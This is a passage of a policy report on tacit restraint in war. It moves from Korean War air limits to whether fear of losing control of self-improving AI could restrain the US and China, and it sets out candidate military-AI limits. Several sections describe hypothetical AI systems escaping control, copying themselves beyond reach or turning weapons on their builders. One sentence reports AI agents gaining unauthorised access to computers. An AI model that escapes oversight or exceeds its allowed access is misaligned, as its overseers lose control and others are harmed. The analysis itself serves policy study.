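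Many American pilots later admitted in memoirs and interviews that they had chased MiG fighters into Manchuria anyway, sometimes as far as the MiGs' airfields, and that some of their commanders knew. The evidence comes mostly from the pilots themselves, so nobody can count the crossings reliably. The crossings brought no major reprisal. China could have publicized them by producing wreckage or witnesses, but that would also have exposed the Soviet pilots flying there. The chases also did much less damage than a bombing campaign would have. They could have served as a reason to widen the war on almost any day, so the fact that they were tolerated suggests that neither side was looking for one.

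The United States, by contrast, publicly acknowledged an accidental attack on Soviet territory. On 8 October 1950, two American jets attacked a Soviet airfield at Sukhaya Rechka, near Vladivostok. In a published report to the Security Council, the UN Command blamed a navigational error and poor judgment. It said the pilots had failed to identify the target and had broken strict orders to stay out of Soviet territory. The command relieved the group's commander and took disciplinary action against both pilots.

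This mistake was easier to admit than the one at Bari in 1943. The Soviets already knew who had attacked them, and punishing the commander made it more believable that no government had ordered the raid. Ovodenko notes that Soviet protests were perfunctory. American officials took this as further evidence that Moscow meant to stay out of the war, but Soviet pilots entered combat about three weeks later.

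### Pressure on the limits in 1952 and 1953

The United States lifted several lesser restrictions but kept the one on the border. In 1950 it had stopped bombing Rashin, a North Korean port near the Soviet frontier. Ridgway asked to attack the port in the summer of 1951, arguing that the enemy was using it for supplies, and American bombers struck it in August.

The restriction on attacking the power plants on the Yalu lasted longer. The plants supplied Manchuria as well as North Korea, and American diplomats at first wanted to keep them intact for bargaining. In March 1951 Dean Rusk of the State Department told Bradley that they no longer mattered for that purpose. On 19 June 1952, with armistice talks deadlocked over prisoners, the Chiefs removed the restriction with Truman's approval, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

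Four days later, hundreds of American aircraft attacked the Suiho power station and other plants. They hit Suiho's generating equipment on the Korean bank and left the dam standing. North Korea lost most of its electricity for about two weeks, and Manchuria lost part of its supply. Many of the MiGs based across the river flew inland instead of defending the plant. The British government, which the United States had not consulted, faced an angry Parliament.

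China therefore suffered real damage without a bomb landing on its soil, and it did not bomb South Korea or Japan in response. This supports Schelling's view that a conspicuous boundary can matter more than the harm done near it. But Chinese leaders may have lacked a good way to respond.

In November 1950 Truman alarmed his allies by telling reporters that the United States was considering using nuclear weapons, and in April 1951 he sent atomic bombs to the Pacific. Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded him in January 1953, talked with his advisers about using them. In May the National Security Council agreed that if the United States had to expand the war, it would probably attack China and use nuclear weapons.

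Eisenhower later credited the threat of atomic war with producing the armistice of July 1953. In May, his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had told India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that if the talks failed, the United States would probably make a stronger military effort, which might extend the area of conflict. The American record of the conversation contains no nuclear threat, and Nehru denied passing on any such message.

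The historians Roger Dingman and Rosemary Foot have questioned Eisenhower's account, and documents from Soviet archives have since strengthened their case. Stalin died on 5 March. Two weeks later his successors resolved to end the war, and on 30 March Zhou made the main concession on prisoners, weeks before Dulles spoke to Nehru. That concession left details to settle, and the communist side accepted most of the final American terms in early June. The threat may have hastened that acceptance if Beijing heard it, but it cannot explain the earlier decision to seek peace.

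### Whether there was a bargain

The best evidence for a bargain comes from American officials. In closed Senate hearings in 1951, Bradley said that the enemy was not using its aircraft against American troops, ports or bases in Japan. Censors cut this testimony from the published transcript. He thought the rules of the war rather favoured the United States. UN forces depended on crowded ports and airfields that would have made excellent targets. Together with the reprisal order of April 1951, his testimony shows that American leaders had come to see the limit at the Yalu as one side of an exchange, although they had first observed it for other reasons.

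Those other reasons remained strong. The allies opposed a wider war, the United States wanted to keep its forces for the defence of Europe, and China had a treaty with the Soviet Union. Vandenberg also warned that a campaign over Manchuria would wear out an air force that was too small for it. American leaders might well have stayed south of the river even if a few Chinese bombers had reached Pusan.

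China held back in the air largely because its air force was weak, with about 200 combat aircraft when it entered the war. In 1951 it tried to prepare airfields in North Korea from which to support its troops, but American bombers repeatedly wrecked them. That autumn Chinese bombers attacked islands near the mouth of the Yalu and suffered heavy losses. These attempts show that China had not renounced air power inside Korea.

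Weakness is a less convincing explanation later in the war. In November 1952 the CIA (1952) reported up to 45 jet light bombers in northern Manchuria, though it did not know whether they were ready to fight. The bombers never attacked South Korea or Japan. Fear of American retaliation is a plausible reason, but historians have far less evidence of what Chinese and Soviet leaders thought they were getting in return for their restraint than of what American leaders thought.

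The United States did not withhold nuclear weapons in return for similar restraint by the states it was openly fighting. China and North Korea had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had very few. In his 2008 preface, Schelling counted Korea among the wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. Fear of what the Soviet army could do in Europe may still have deterred the United States.

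Both coalitions could also accept a draw. Schuessler argues in the Goddard roundtable that governments keep wars secret and limited when they can accept losing, but that this would not apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where the stakes would be high. China's conduct in Korea partly contradicts his argument. Mao's government believed in 1950 that an American army on the Yalu threatened its survival, and it still fought only in Korea. But it achieved its most important aim within a few months, when its troops drove that army back from the border. A government losing a war over Taiwan might have no comparable result to settle for.

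## Whether fear of losing control of AI would restrain states at war

The main risk to an army that used gas first was that the enemy might answer with gas. An AI system outside human control could hurt the state that built it even if the enemy did nothing. It might shut down the state's own networks, direct weapons at its troops, or copy itself to computers where nobody could remove it. A government that believed this might hold back from self-improving AI even without a threat of reprisal, and its restraint would be worthwhile even if it could not detect an enemy breach.

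The damage from losing control of AI might also reach the enemy, which would give each side a reason to want the other to stay in control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But the superpowers were not fighting each other. A belligerent might be glad to see an enemy lose control of its AI if it expected the damage to stay inside the enemy's borders, so this part of the argument depends on the damage spreading.

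### Weapons that endangered their users

Gas was hard to control at first. At Loos, in September 1915, British chlorine drifted back over British trenches in places. Armies kept using gas, and came to rely on artillery shells that released it well away from their own men.

Biological weapons are a closer precedent, because a disease can keep spreading after the attacker wants it to stop. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, describes how a secret Japanese army unit under the military doctor Ishii Shiro bred plague, cholera and other diseases and tested them on prisoners. In October 1940, Japanese bombers dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo, killing 106 people. In the Zhejiang campaign of 1942, the unit spread disease, mainly cholera, over a battlefield that Japanese troops then overran. Tsuneishi estimates that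 this caused more than 10,000 casualties and 1,700 deaths among Japanese soldiers.

Those figures come from one Japanese medic, whom American forces captured at the end of 1944. He told interrogators that he had seen statistics at a headquarters in Nanjing showing more than 1,700 dead, and he suspected the true number was higher. In the passage Tsuneishi quotes, the medic gives no source for the 10,000. EBSCO's *Unit 731* gives a much lower figure: more than one thousand soldiers infected with cholera. Japanese authorities destroyed many of the unit's records at the end of the war, so the scale of the accident remains uncertain.

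According to Tsuneishi, the Japanese army's general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons, but it then demanded a method that would keep Japanese troops safe. Ishii's unit developed a pottery bomb that could scatter plague fleas with very little explosive. China could not reply in kind, so the danger to Japan's own men was one of the few things that might have stopped the programme. Instead, it led to a search for a safer weapon. A government whose AI system escaped might likewise improve its safeguards and carry on.

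The United States unilaterally renounced biological weapons in November 1969, when President Richard Nixon called their consequences "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". The country still had nuclear weapons for deterrence, so it gave up little. The Soviet government knew the same biology, but after joining the treaty against these weapons in 1972, it secretly expanded its own programme.

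Nuclear physicists faced a more extreme version of the problem during the Second World War, when some wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The work continued because calculations indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, but nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI.

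### A model of two belligerents

A simple model illustrates how much the two sides would have to fear losing control of AI to hold back. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are arbitrary.

Two states at war each choose whether to hold back from self-improving AI or push ahead with it. A side that pushes ahead alone and keeps control gains w, and its enemy loses w. If both push ahead and keep control, their gains cancel out. Each push carries an independent probability p of loss of control, which makes each side lose L and wipes out any gain. The table shows one side's average payoff.

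| | Enemy holds back | Enemy pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −(1−p)w − pL |
| **Push ahead** | (1−p)w − pL | −(2p−p²)L |

The term 2p−p² is the chance that at least one of two systems escapes control, or 1−(1−p)².

Against an enemy that holds back, restraint is worth 0. It is the better choice if (1−p)w − pL is below zero, which means

p > w/(w+L).

Against an enemy that pushes, a government bears the risk pL from the enemy's system whatever it does. Holding back costs it a further (1−p)w, because the enemy may gain the advantage. Pushing costs it a further p(1−p)L, because its own system may fail when the enemy's does not. Holding back is therefore better if p(1−p)L > (1−p)w, which means

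p > w/L.

The second threshold is always higher than the first, so a state needs more fear to hold back when its enemy is pushing ahead. In the next table, L is 100.

| | w = 10, p = 20% | w = 50, p = 20% | w = 50, p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold if the enemy holds back | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| Threshold if the enemy pushes | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Payoff from pushing alone | −12 | 20 | −10 |
| Payoff from holding back alone | −28 | −60 | −70 |
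| Payoff if both push | −36 | −36 | −64 |
| Result | Both hold back | Both push | Either can last |

In the first column, each side holds back regardless of what the other does, so neither needs to detect breaches or threaten reprisals. This is the pure form of the argument, but it describes self-interest rather than tacit restraint. An example is a state that keeps human control over its nuclear weapons whatever its enemy does.

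The second column is a prisoner's dilemma, although the risk of disaster is the same as in the first column. In a repeated game, the threat of permanent retaliation could sustain restraint if δ, the weight each state puts on the next round, were at least 20/56, or about 0.36. That condition looks easy to meet, but self-improving AI might win the war before the enemy could respond, and losing control of a system might leave neither government able to respond.

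The third column shows tacit restraint in the proper sense, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to push if the other pushes. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that its enemy is holding back too.

Only the ratio of w to L affects the thresholds. A government that feared human extinction enough to set L at 10,000 would hold back at a risk of about half a percent, even with w at 50. War raises the ratio, because an advantage that would bring influence in peacetime could decide who governs Taiwan in a war.

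### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Nobody knows p, so each government will act on its own estimate. Suppose that w is 10 and one government puts the risk at 20 percent while the other puts it at 5 percent. The sceptical government pushes ahead, and the worried one holds back because its 20 percent estimate is above both thresholds. The worried government probably loses the advantage and still faces the danger from the enemy's system.

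With w at 50, disagreement about the risk can lead both sides to race. If one government puts the risk at 40 percent and the other at 20 percent, the second will push whatever the first does. The first would have held back against a restrained enemy, but it expects a push, so it pushes too. By the first government's estimate, the chance that at least one system escapes control is then 64 percent. Two governments that both put the risk at 40 percent could also end up racing if each thought the other put it at 20 percent.

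Each side would therefore need to convince the other that it was afraid. Its enemy would have little reason to believe it, because a government that planned to push ahead with AI would also benefit from persuading its enemy that AI was too dangerous to use. Churchill and Roosevelt could back their warnings about gas with stocks of gas and bombers to drop it. A government would find it harder to show that it feared its own technology, unless it gave something up where the enemy could see it.

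### What the model leaves out

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two risks are independent. American and Chinese laboratories might use similar training methods and fail for the same reason. If the two systems would always fail together, a second push would add no danger, so a state whose enemy was pushing would never gain by holding back, however high p was.

The model also treats p as fixed, but a government could spend time and money on safety, as the Japanese army tried to do with its new bomb. Each improvement in safety would make pushing more attractive, and one that only seemed to work would be worse than none. Governments can also choose how fast to push, and going a little faster than last month is the kind of step Schelling thought was hard to limit.

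A loss of control also might not harm both sides equally. The risk that a system would wreck only its builder's power grid would deter the builder, but the enemy might welcome the damage. The argument is especially weak for less capable AI, which might be very useful in a war while posing little danger to anyone but its operators and its targets. A state at war would gain little extra safety by not using it.

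Finally, w and L are probably linked, because losing control of an AI system powerful enough to defeat a great power would be terrible. Katzke and Futerman base their argument on this link.

### Published arguments about racing

Katzke and Futerman assume that artificial superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, because that is the usual reason for racing. Without estimating the chance of losing control, they argue that this assumption makes losing control both more dangerous and more likely. A system that could overwhelm every army would endanger its own builder if it escaped. The advantage would also be decisive only if the system improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would leave little time for control methods to keep pace.

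They conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint but each would race if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. To match the paper's text, a state that races alone should get 2 and the state left behind should get 0. The published table appears to swap these two numbers, which would make cooperation best whatever the other state does. With the corrected numbers, a state should cooperate if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, well below the 37.5 percent threshold above.

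The difference arises because Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek survival and don't value dominance for its own sake. The model above can include this assumption if w is split into g, the pusher's gain, and d, the enemy's loss. The thresholds become g/(g+L) against a restrained enemy and d/L against one that pushes. A state that wants only to be safe has a g of zero, so it holds back against a restrained enemy at any risk above zero. That may describe two wary states at peace. But in a war over Taiwan, both governments would be trying to win something by force, so g would be well above zero for each and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

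Katzke and Futerman also describe how a state concerned with its survival could choose to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, it will build, because building carries the lower risk. Reliable evidence of Chinese restraint would reverse the decision by lowering the estimated chance that China will build to below 10 percent, but in wartime each side would be trying to hide that sort of evidence.

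*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which states or companies choose how careful to be. Each team has a level of capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first, and its chosen safety level is the probability that all goes well. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than disaster.

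With two teams, capability ranging over the same scale as safety, and enmity at 1, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67 percent if both teams know both. With enmity at 0.5, the chances fall to zero and 42 percent. War would raise enmity, probably close to 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, but a government facing destruction might have that preference.

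The danger rises as states learn more about each other's progress, because a state that knows its rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. This complicates the advice to build trust through transparency. The same source, such as a spy inside an AI laboratory, might reveal both that an enemy is holding back, which helps restraint, and that it has nearly caught up, which can destroy that restraint.

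Rendall and colleagues add that safety research could help even if states never agree on a limit, because a state that finds a way to control advanced AI has a reason to share it and others have a reason to adopt it. In the two-player model, sharing the method lowers p for both sides, which makes each push less likely to lead to loss of control but can tempt a restrained government to push. With w at 50, for example, cutting p from 40 to 20 percent turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides held back before the cut and push after it, the total risk of losing control rises from zero to 36 percent.

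### The case for pushing ahead anyway

Some scholars doubt that the danger is real. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the idea of a runaway increase in machine intelligence, and the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something that no one can yet conceive of. Fearon also thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who concluded in a 2023 review of the evidence that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

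Some doubts of this kind also weaken the case for pushing ahead with AI. If new inventions must still pass through factories and training before they reach an army, as some sceptics point out, self-improving AI would bring little benefit in a war that lasted months. A government would then have less to gain as well as less to fear. Such doubts threaten restraint only when a government believes that AI will be both decisive and controllable.

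The other objection is that losing control of AI is a real danger but defeat would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race, partly because a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States got that far, and that Washington might not choose to spend its lead on safety. Their second point is stronger in wartime, because a president whose forces were losing ships every day would find it very hard to pause for safety.

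Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the premise that a lead in AI would last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gave up safeguards for speed would soon have neither the safeguards nor the lead. This is a good argument about a long peacetime competition, but a state at war could still think a three-month lead worthwhile if it expected to decide the war within two months.

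Katzke and Futerman warn that even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people running it enormous power at home and make a coup much easier. This danger might restrain rulers more than the risk to humanity does. The Chinese Communist Party's leaders might fear it as much as an American president would, though any of them could also hope to be the person in control.

### What officials in Washington and Beijing have said

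In 2024 the American and Chinese governments seemed to hold very different views on the risk of losing control of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American officials raised concerns about runaway AI at talks in Switzerland that year, but the Chinese delegation dismissed the concerns as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. In the terms of the model, the Chinese suspected that Washington was exaggerating p.

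The US government's tone changed in 2025. Abiri quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told a Paris summit in February that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". President Trump described safeguards as threats to American technological leadership.

Alarm returned in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and officials began discussing an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May. The Los Angeles Times attributes these discussions to alarm in Washington and Beijing, but describes Mythos mainly as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Fear of what people might do with such a model is different from fear that nobody could control it, and the first fear gives a state at war a reason to want one.

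Before the September summit in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had discussed risks including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, but the White House document did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents it would cover. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger might be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, as OpenAI agents had done at an American company that summer.

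The leaders themselves emphasized different things. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that at the White House, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control", while Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Earlier that month, Trump had said that whoever wins AI wins.

In November the two met again in China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term both governments had agreed to use.) No written statement included this. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent also told an American audience he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing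 advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". At a summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed any global regulation that would stifle the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it".

Officials on both sides therefore now acknowledge the danger in public, which the Chinese delegation did not do in 2024. But in these statements they have not said how large they think the danger is, or that either country would accept a military disadvantage to avoid it. Keeping humans involved in military decisions would also not restrict research on self-improving AI.

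The conduct of the American and Chinese governments is better evidence of their views than their speeches, and it suggests that neither has made up its mind about whether AI will be decisive. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would be odd if it expected the first superintelligence to dominate the world. They also find little public sign that China is racing to build one. If neither government yet believes that AI will be decisive, their present caution is a poor guide to how they would act once one of them came to believe it.

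### A government that is losing

Expecting defeat changes the calculation even if p stays the same. Suppose a government expects to lose the war and values defeat at −60 and loss of control at −100. If self-improving AI would certainly rescue it unless the system escaped, the government should go ahead at any risk of escape below 60 percent. If the system had only a one in four chance of reversing the war even when it stayed under control, the tolerable risk would fall to about 27 percent. A ruler who considered his own fall as bad as loss of control would accept any risk short of certainty, however small the system's chance of reversing the war.

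Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. They had a peacetime race in mind, and a government whose army was collapsing would have a stronger motive to accept that risk.

A document in the National Archives shows that Allied planners worried about such a gamble in 1944. They could not tell whether Japan was studying biological weapons for defence or preparing to use them as "a desperate means to avert defeat". Japan lost the war without using them against American forces. Germany did not use its nerve gas, although several Nazi leaders had stopped caring about the consequences. These cases show that losing governments don't always use their most dangerous weapons, but both governments also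 had to consider how the Allies would retaliate.

Lack of time might restrain a losing government more than fear of losing control of AI would. Japan already had germ bombs and Germany already had nerve gas in storage, but self-improving AI would have to produce something useful before it could affect the fighting. A regime with three weeks left might see no point in gambling on it, though one that expected to lose in a year could start early, while its data centres still had power.

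Hitler could not have begun a gas war without the cooperation of generals, factory managers and aircrews, but removing the safeguards from an AI project might take only a small team that shared its leader's view of defeat.

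## Which limits on AI an enemy could recognise

Two governments that both feared losing control of AI would still have to avoid the same use of it. If one gave up autonomous drones and the other kept AI out of its nuclear command, each would believe that it alone was showing restraint.

### What past limits had in common

The five conditions tested so far come from a list that Lamberth and Scharre divide into desirability (how much states want a limit) and feasibility (whether they could keep to one). A weapon can count as horrible because it is cruel, kills indiscriminately, tempts states to strike first, or threatens rulers' hold on power, as the crossbow did when popes banned it. A weapon's usefulness usually matters more than how horrible it is. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet states have found gas much easier to give up.

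The table gives some of their cases, with the reasons they offer.

| Limit | What happened | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No projectiles that spread gas (1899) | Broken in the First World War | The wording left out canisters, and nobody yet knew how useful gas would be |
| No bombing of undefended cities (1907) | Broken | Diplomats did not foresee how weak air defences would be |
| Submarines must warn merchant ships and rescue crews | Broken in both world wars | Surfacing exposed submarines to attack |
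| Limits on missile defences (1972) | Kept until the United States withdrew in 2002 | Only two states had to agree, and the rules covered building in peacetime |
| No lasers designed to blind (1995) | Kept so far | The ban covers a weapon's intended purpose, so nobody had to predict the technology |
| No anti-personnel mines (1997) | Mostly kept by members | The ban is total |

The record of total bans is weaker than the last row suggests. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 five European states that feared Russia decided to leave it. The claim that states give up weapons of little value is also partly circular. Gas, for example, looks like a poor weapon today partly because armies stopped using it. Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements between states, so applying their argument to limits that nobody agreed on extends it.

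The conditions described earlier suggest two tests for a limit: whether both sides would draw the line in the same place, and whether a side that kept to it would give up too much in battle. "No AI" fails both. Lamberth and Scharre point out that people disagree about what counts as AI, and they compare such a ban to nineteenth-century states promising "No industrialization". A limit therefore has to single out a particular use of AI. Of the five candidates below, two come from accounts of talks between American and Chinese leaders. The other three are hypothetical, and the judgements about how they would fare in a war are inference.

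### Humans decide on nuclear use

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary made the same point. Little further cooperation on AI had followed by May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports.

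A computer that launched a missile without anyone's order would plainly cross this line. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is a harder case. In most accounts, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to attack if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Officers had set the system up and other officers would have received the order, but no leader would have decided at that moment that the country was under attack.

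The line between making a decision and informing it is also unclear. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. If an AI system instead assessed such a warning, recommended a response and left a president four minutes to approve it, a human would still make the decision, though perhaps only formally.

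American policy went further than the Lima statement on this point. Horowitz quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised a "human in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. But according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the Pentagon also planned to connect nuclear command to a wider network in which AI organises incoming information. A Chinese officer might think this use of AI replaces human judgement, though an American officer might think it helps.

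Most nuclear states would give up very little by keeping the limit, because leaders rarely want to hand this decision to a machine. Horowitz argues that how much a state gives up depends on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear strike. A government that feared losing its missiles or its leaders within minutes would have more reason to automate. In a war over Taiwan, American attacks on Chinese radars and command posts could create this fear even if they were meant to weaken China's conventional forces. The Pentagon expected China's arsenal to grow from about 500 operational warheads to more than 1,000 by 2030. That growth alarms the United States, but it might make the limit easier for China to keep by making it more confident that it could retaliate.

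### No major military action launched by AI alone

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had just returned from the trip, described their agreement to CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the limit in three ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

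These are three different limits. A ban on AI making *any* military decision alone would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile. A ban on AI taking *major* actions alone would probably allow the gun. A ban on AI *launching* operations would let it run an offensive for weeks after a general had started it.

The Chinese account describes none of these. In its official report on the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua wrote that Xi called for the two countries to communicate more, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's view of what the countries should do and mentioned no agreement on military decisions. The English version in the state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is similar. Xinhua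 also used different names for the technology, with "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

Trump gave a vaguer account than Bessent. He told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimum limits would be good, but when asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) still noted in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

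Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but a Chinese commander who relied on Xinhua would not learn that a limit on major military actions existed.

No one has defined a "major" action either. A single missile aimed at an aircraft carrier could kill thousands of sailors, while a swarm of 500 cheap drones might hit only decoys. Governments could measure an action by the number of weapons, the likely deaths, the target or the country it is in, and each measure would draw the line in a different place. "Involved" is just as vague. It could describe an officer who studies every target, one who approves a thousand recommendations in an afternoon, or one who authorises software to choose targets for several days.

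The clearest version of this limit would be no autonomous weapons at all, which resembles "no gas". It would also require the greatest military sacrifice. Jamming would cut the radio links to many drones and missiles, and people would be too slow to approve every shot at a large missile salvo. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces have wanted AI partly to make decisions faster than their enemies. The version limited to major operations would require much less sacrifice, since commanders generally want to decide when an offensive starts, but "major" is undefined.

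Lamberth and Scharre suggest avoiding such problems by regulating what an enemy can see instead of the software. If states feared swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that people steer. This line would be much clearer, but both sides would have to give up a weapon they would badly want around Taiwan. Keeping attacks off the enemy's mainland, as in Korea, would also be a visible limit, but it would restrict where states attack rather than their use of AI.

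### National rules on autonomous weapons

American and Chinese policies on autonomous weapons do not supply the missing definition. The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials had to review most such weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempted some defensive systems and allowed the review to be waived for urgent military need. A Secretary of Defense can change the directive without asking Congress.

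China has supported a ban that sounds stricter, but it would cover only weapons that few armed forces would want. At United Nations talks in 2018, its delegation backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its working paper that year narrowly defined such weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" weapons of this kind from "acceptable" ones, which people could suspend at any time.

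If Xi's phrase about human control has the same meaning, an off switch might satisfy it. Bessent's account requires a person to take part in the decision. A drone that chose its own target but obeyed a recall order would pass the Chinese test and might fail the American one. A missile that a captain launched at a particular ship and could not recall would do the reverse.

### No self-spreading cyber agents

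A cyber agent is an AI system that breaks into computers and decides what to do there. One possible limit would bar states from releasing agents that copy themselves to new machines without a person choosing each one. An agent either copies itself this way or doesn't, so this limit has a clearer natural boundary than one that depends on the word "major".

The main difficulty is deciding where one attack ends and spreading begins. An intruder in a military network usually has to move between machines to reach anything valuable. If an agent may do this inside one headquarters, it is unclear whether it may also follow a connection to a supplier, or to a power company that serves both the base and a city. Operators could limit the damage by giving the agent a list of 200 permitted machines, but the enemy would have to guess that the list existed. A simpler rule would forbid any unsupervised copying,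 even inside a single network.

A limit on AI agents that spread by themselves would probably sacrifice less military capability than a ban on autonomous weapons, because human operators could still direct agents against particular targets. They would lose some speed, and they could not easily reach networks with no outside connection. They would also avoid the risk of an agent spreading to their own side. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya program against Ukraine, and it spread by itself to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. American and Chinese organisations use much of the same software, so each government would have a selfish reason to keep an agent from spreading, apart from any fear of reprisals.

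### No AI research run without human direction

This candidate most directly addresses the danger of self-improving AI. A laboratory would clearly cross the line if its systems chose the research questions, ran the experiments and trained their successors without human direction. But human direction can shrink gradually. Researchers might review each experiment this year, each week's results next year, and later only the finished model. Washington and Beijing would not both recognise the same point in that process as the end of human direction.

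Restraint could do a government great harm, because it would be slowing work it hoped might win the war. Trump had already ruled out "putting on brakes" in peacetime. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said in September that the United States led China by at least a year and that he was not looking to open up its work. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. An opponent of limits could reasonably add that a state needs that power most in wartime.

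Computing hardware might offer a more recognisable line. Lamberth and Scharre note that developers trained the leading models on thousands of specialised chips for weeks at a time, while using a finished model takes far less computing. Belligerents could, in theory, stop new training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing. But that limit would be arbitrary, and nothing would lead both sides to choose the same one. It would also go out of date, because AI developers find ways to get the same results with less computing. From 2012 to 2021, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance at classifying images halved about every nine months. If other kinds of AI improved at that pace, the computing needed for a given ability would fall to a sixteenth of its original amount in three years.

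A rule of "no new large training runs" would be clearer than any ceiling, but it would favour whichever side was ahead when the war started. China would have particular reason to be suspicious, because Washington has used chip controls to hold back Chinese AI. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen talks, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move.

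### No attacks on the systems that contain an enemy's AI

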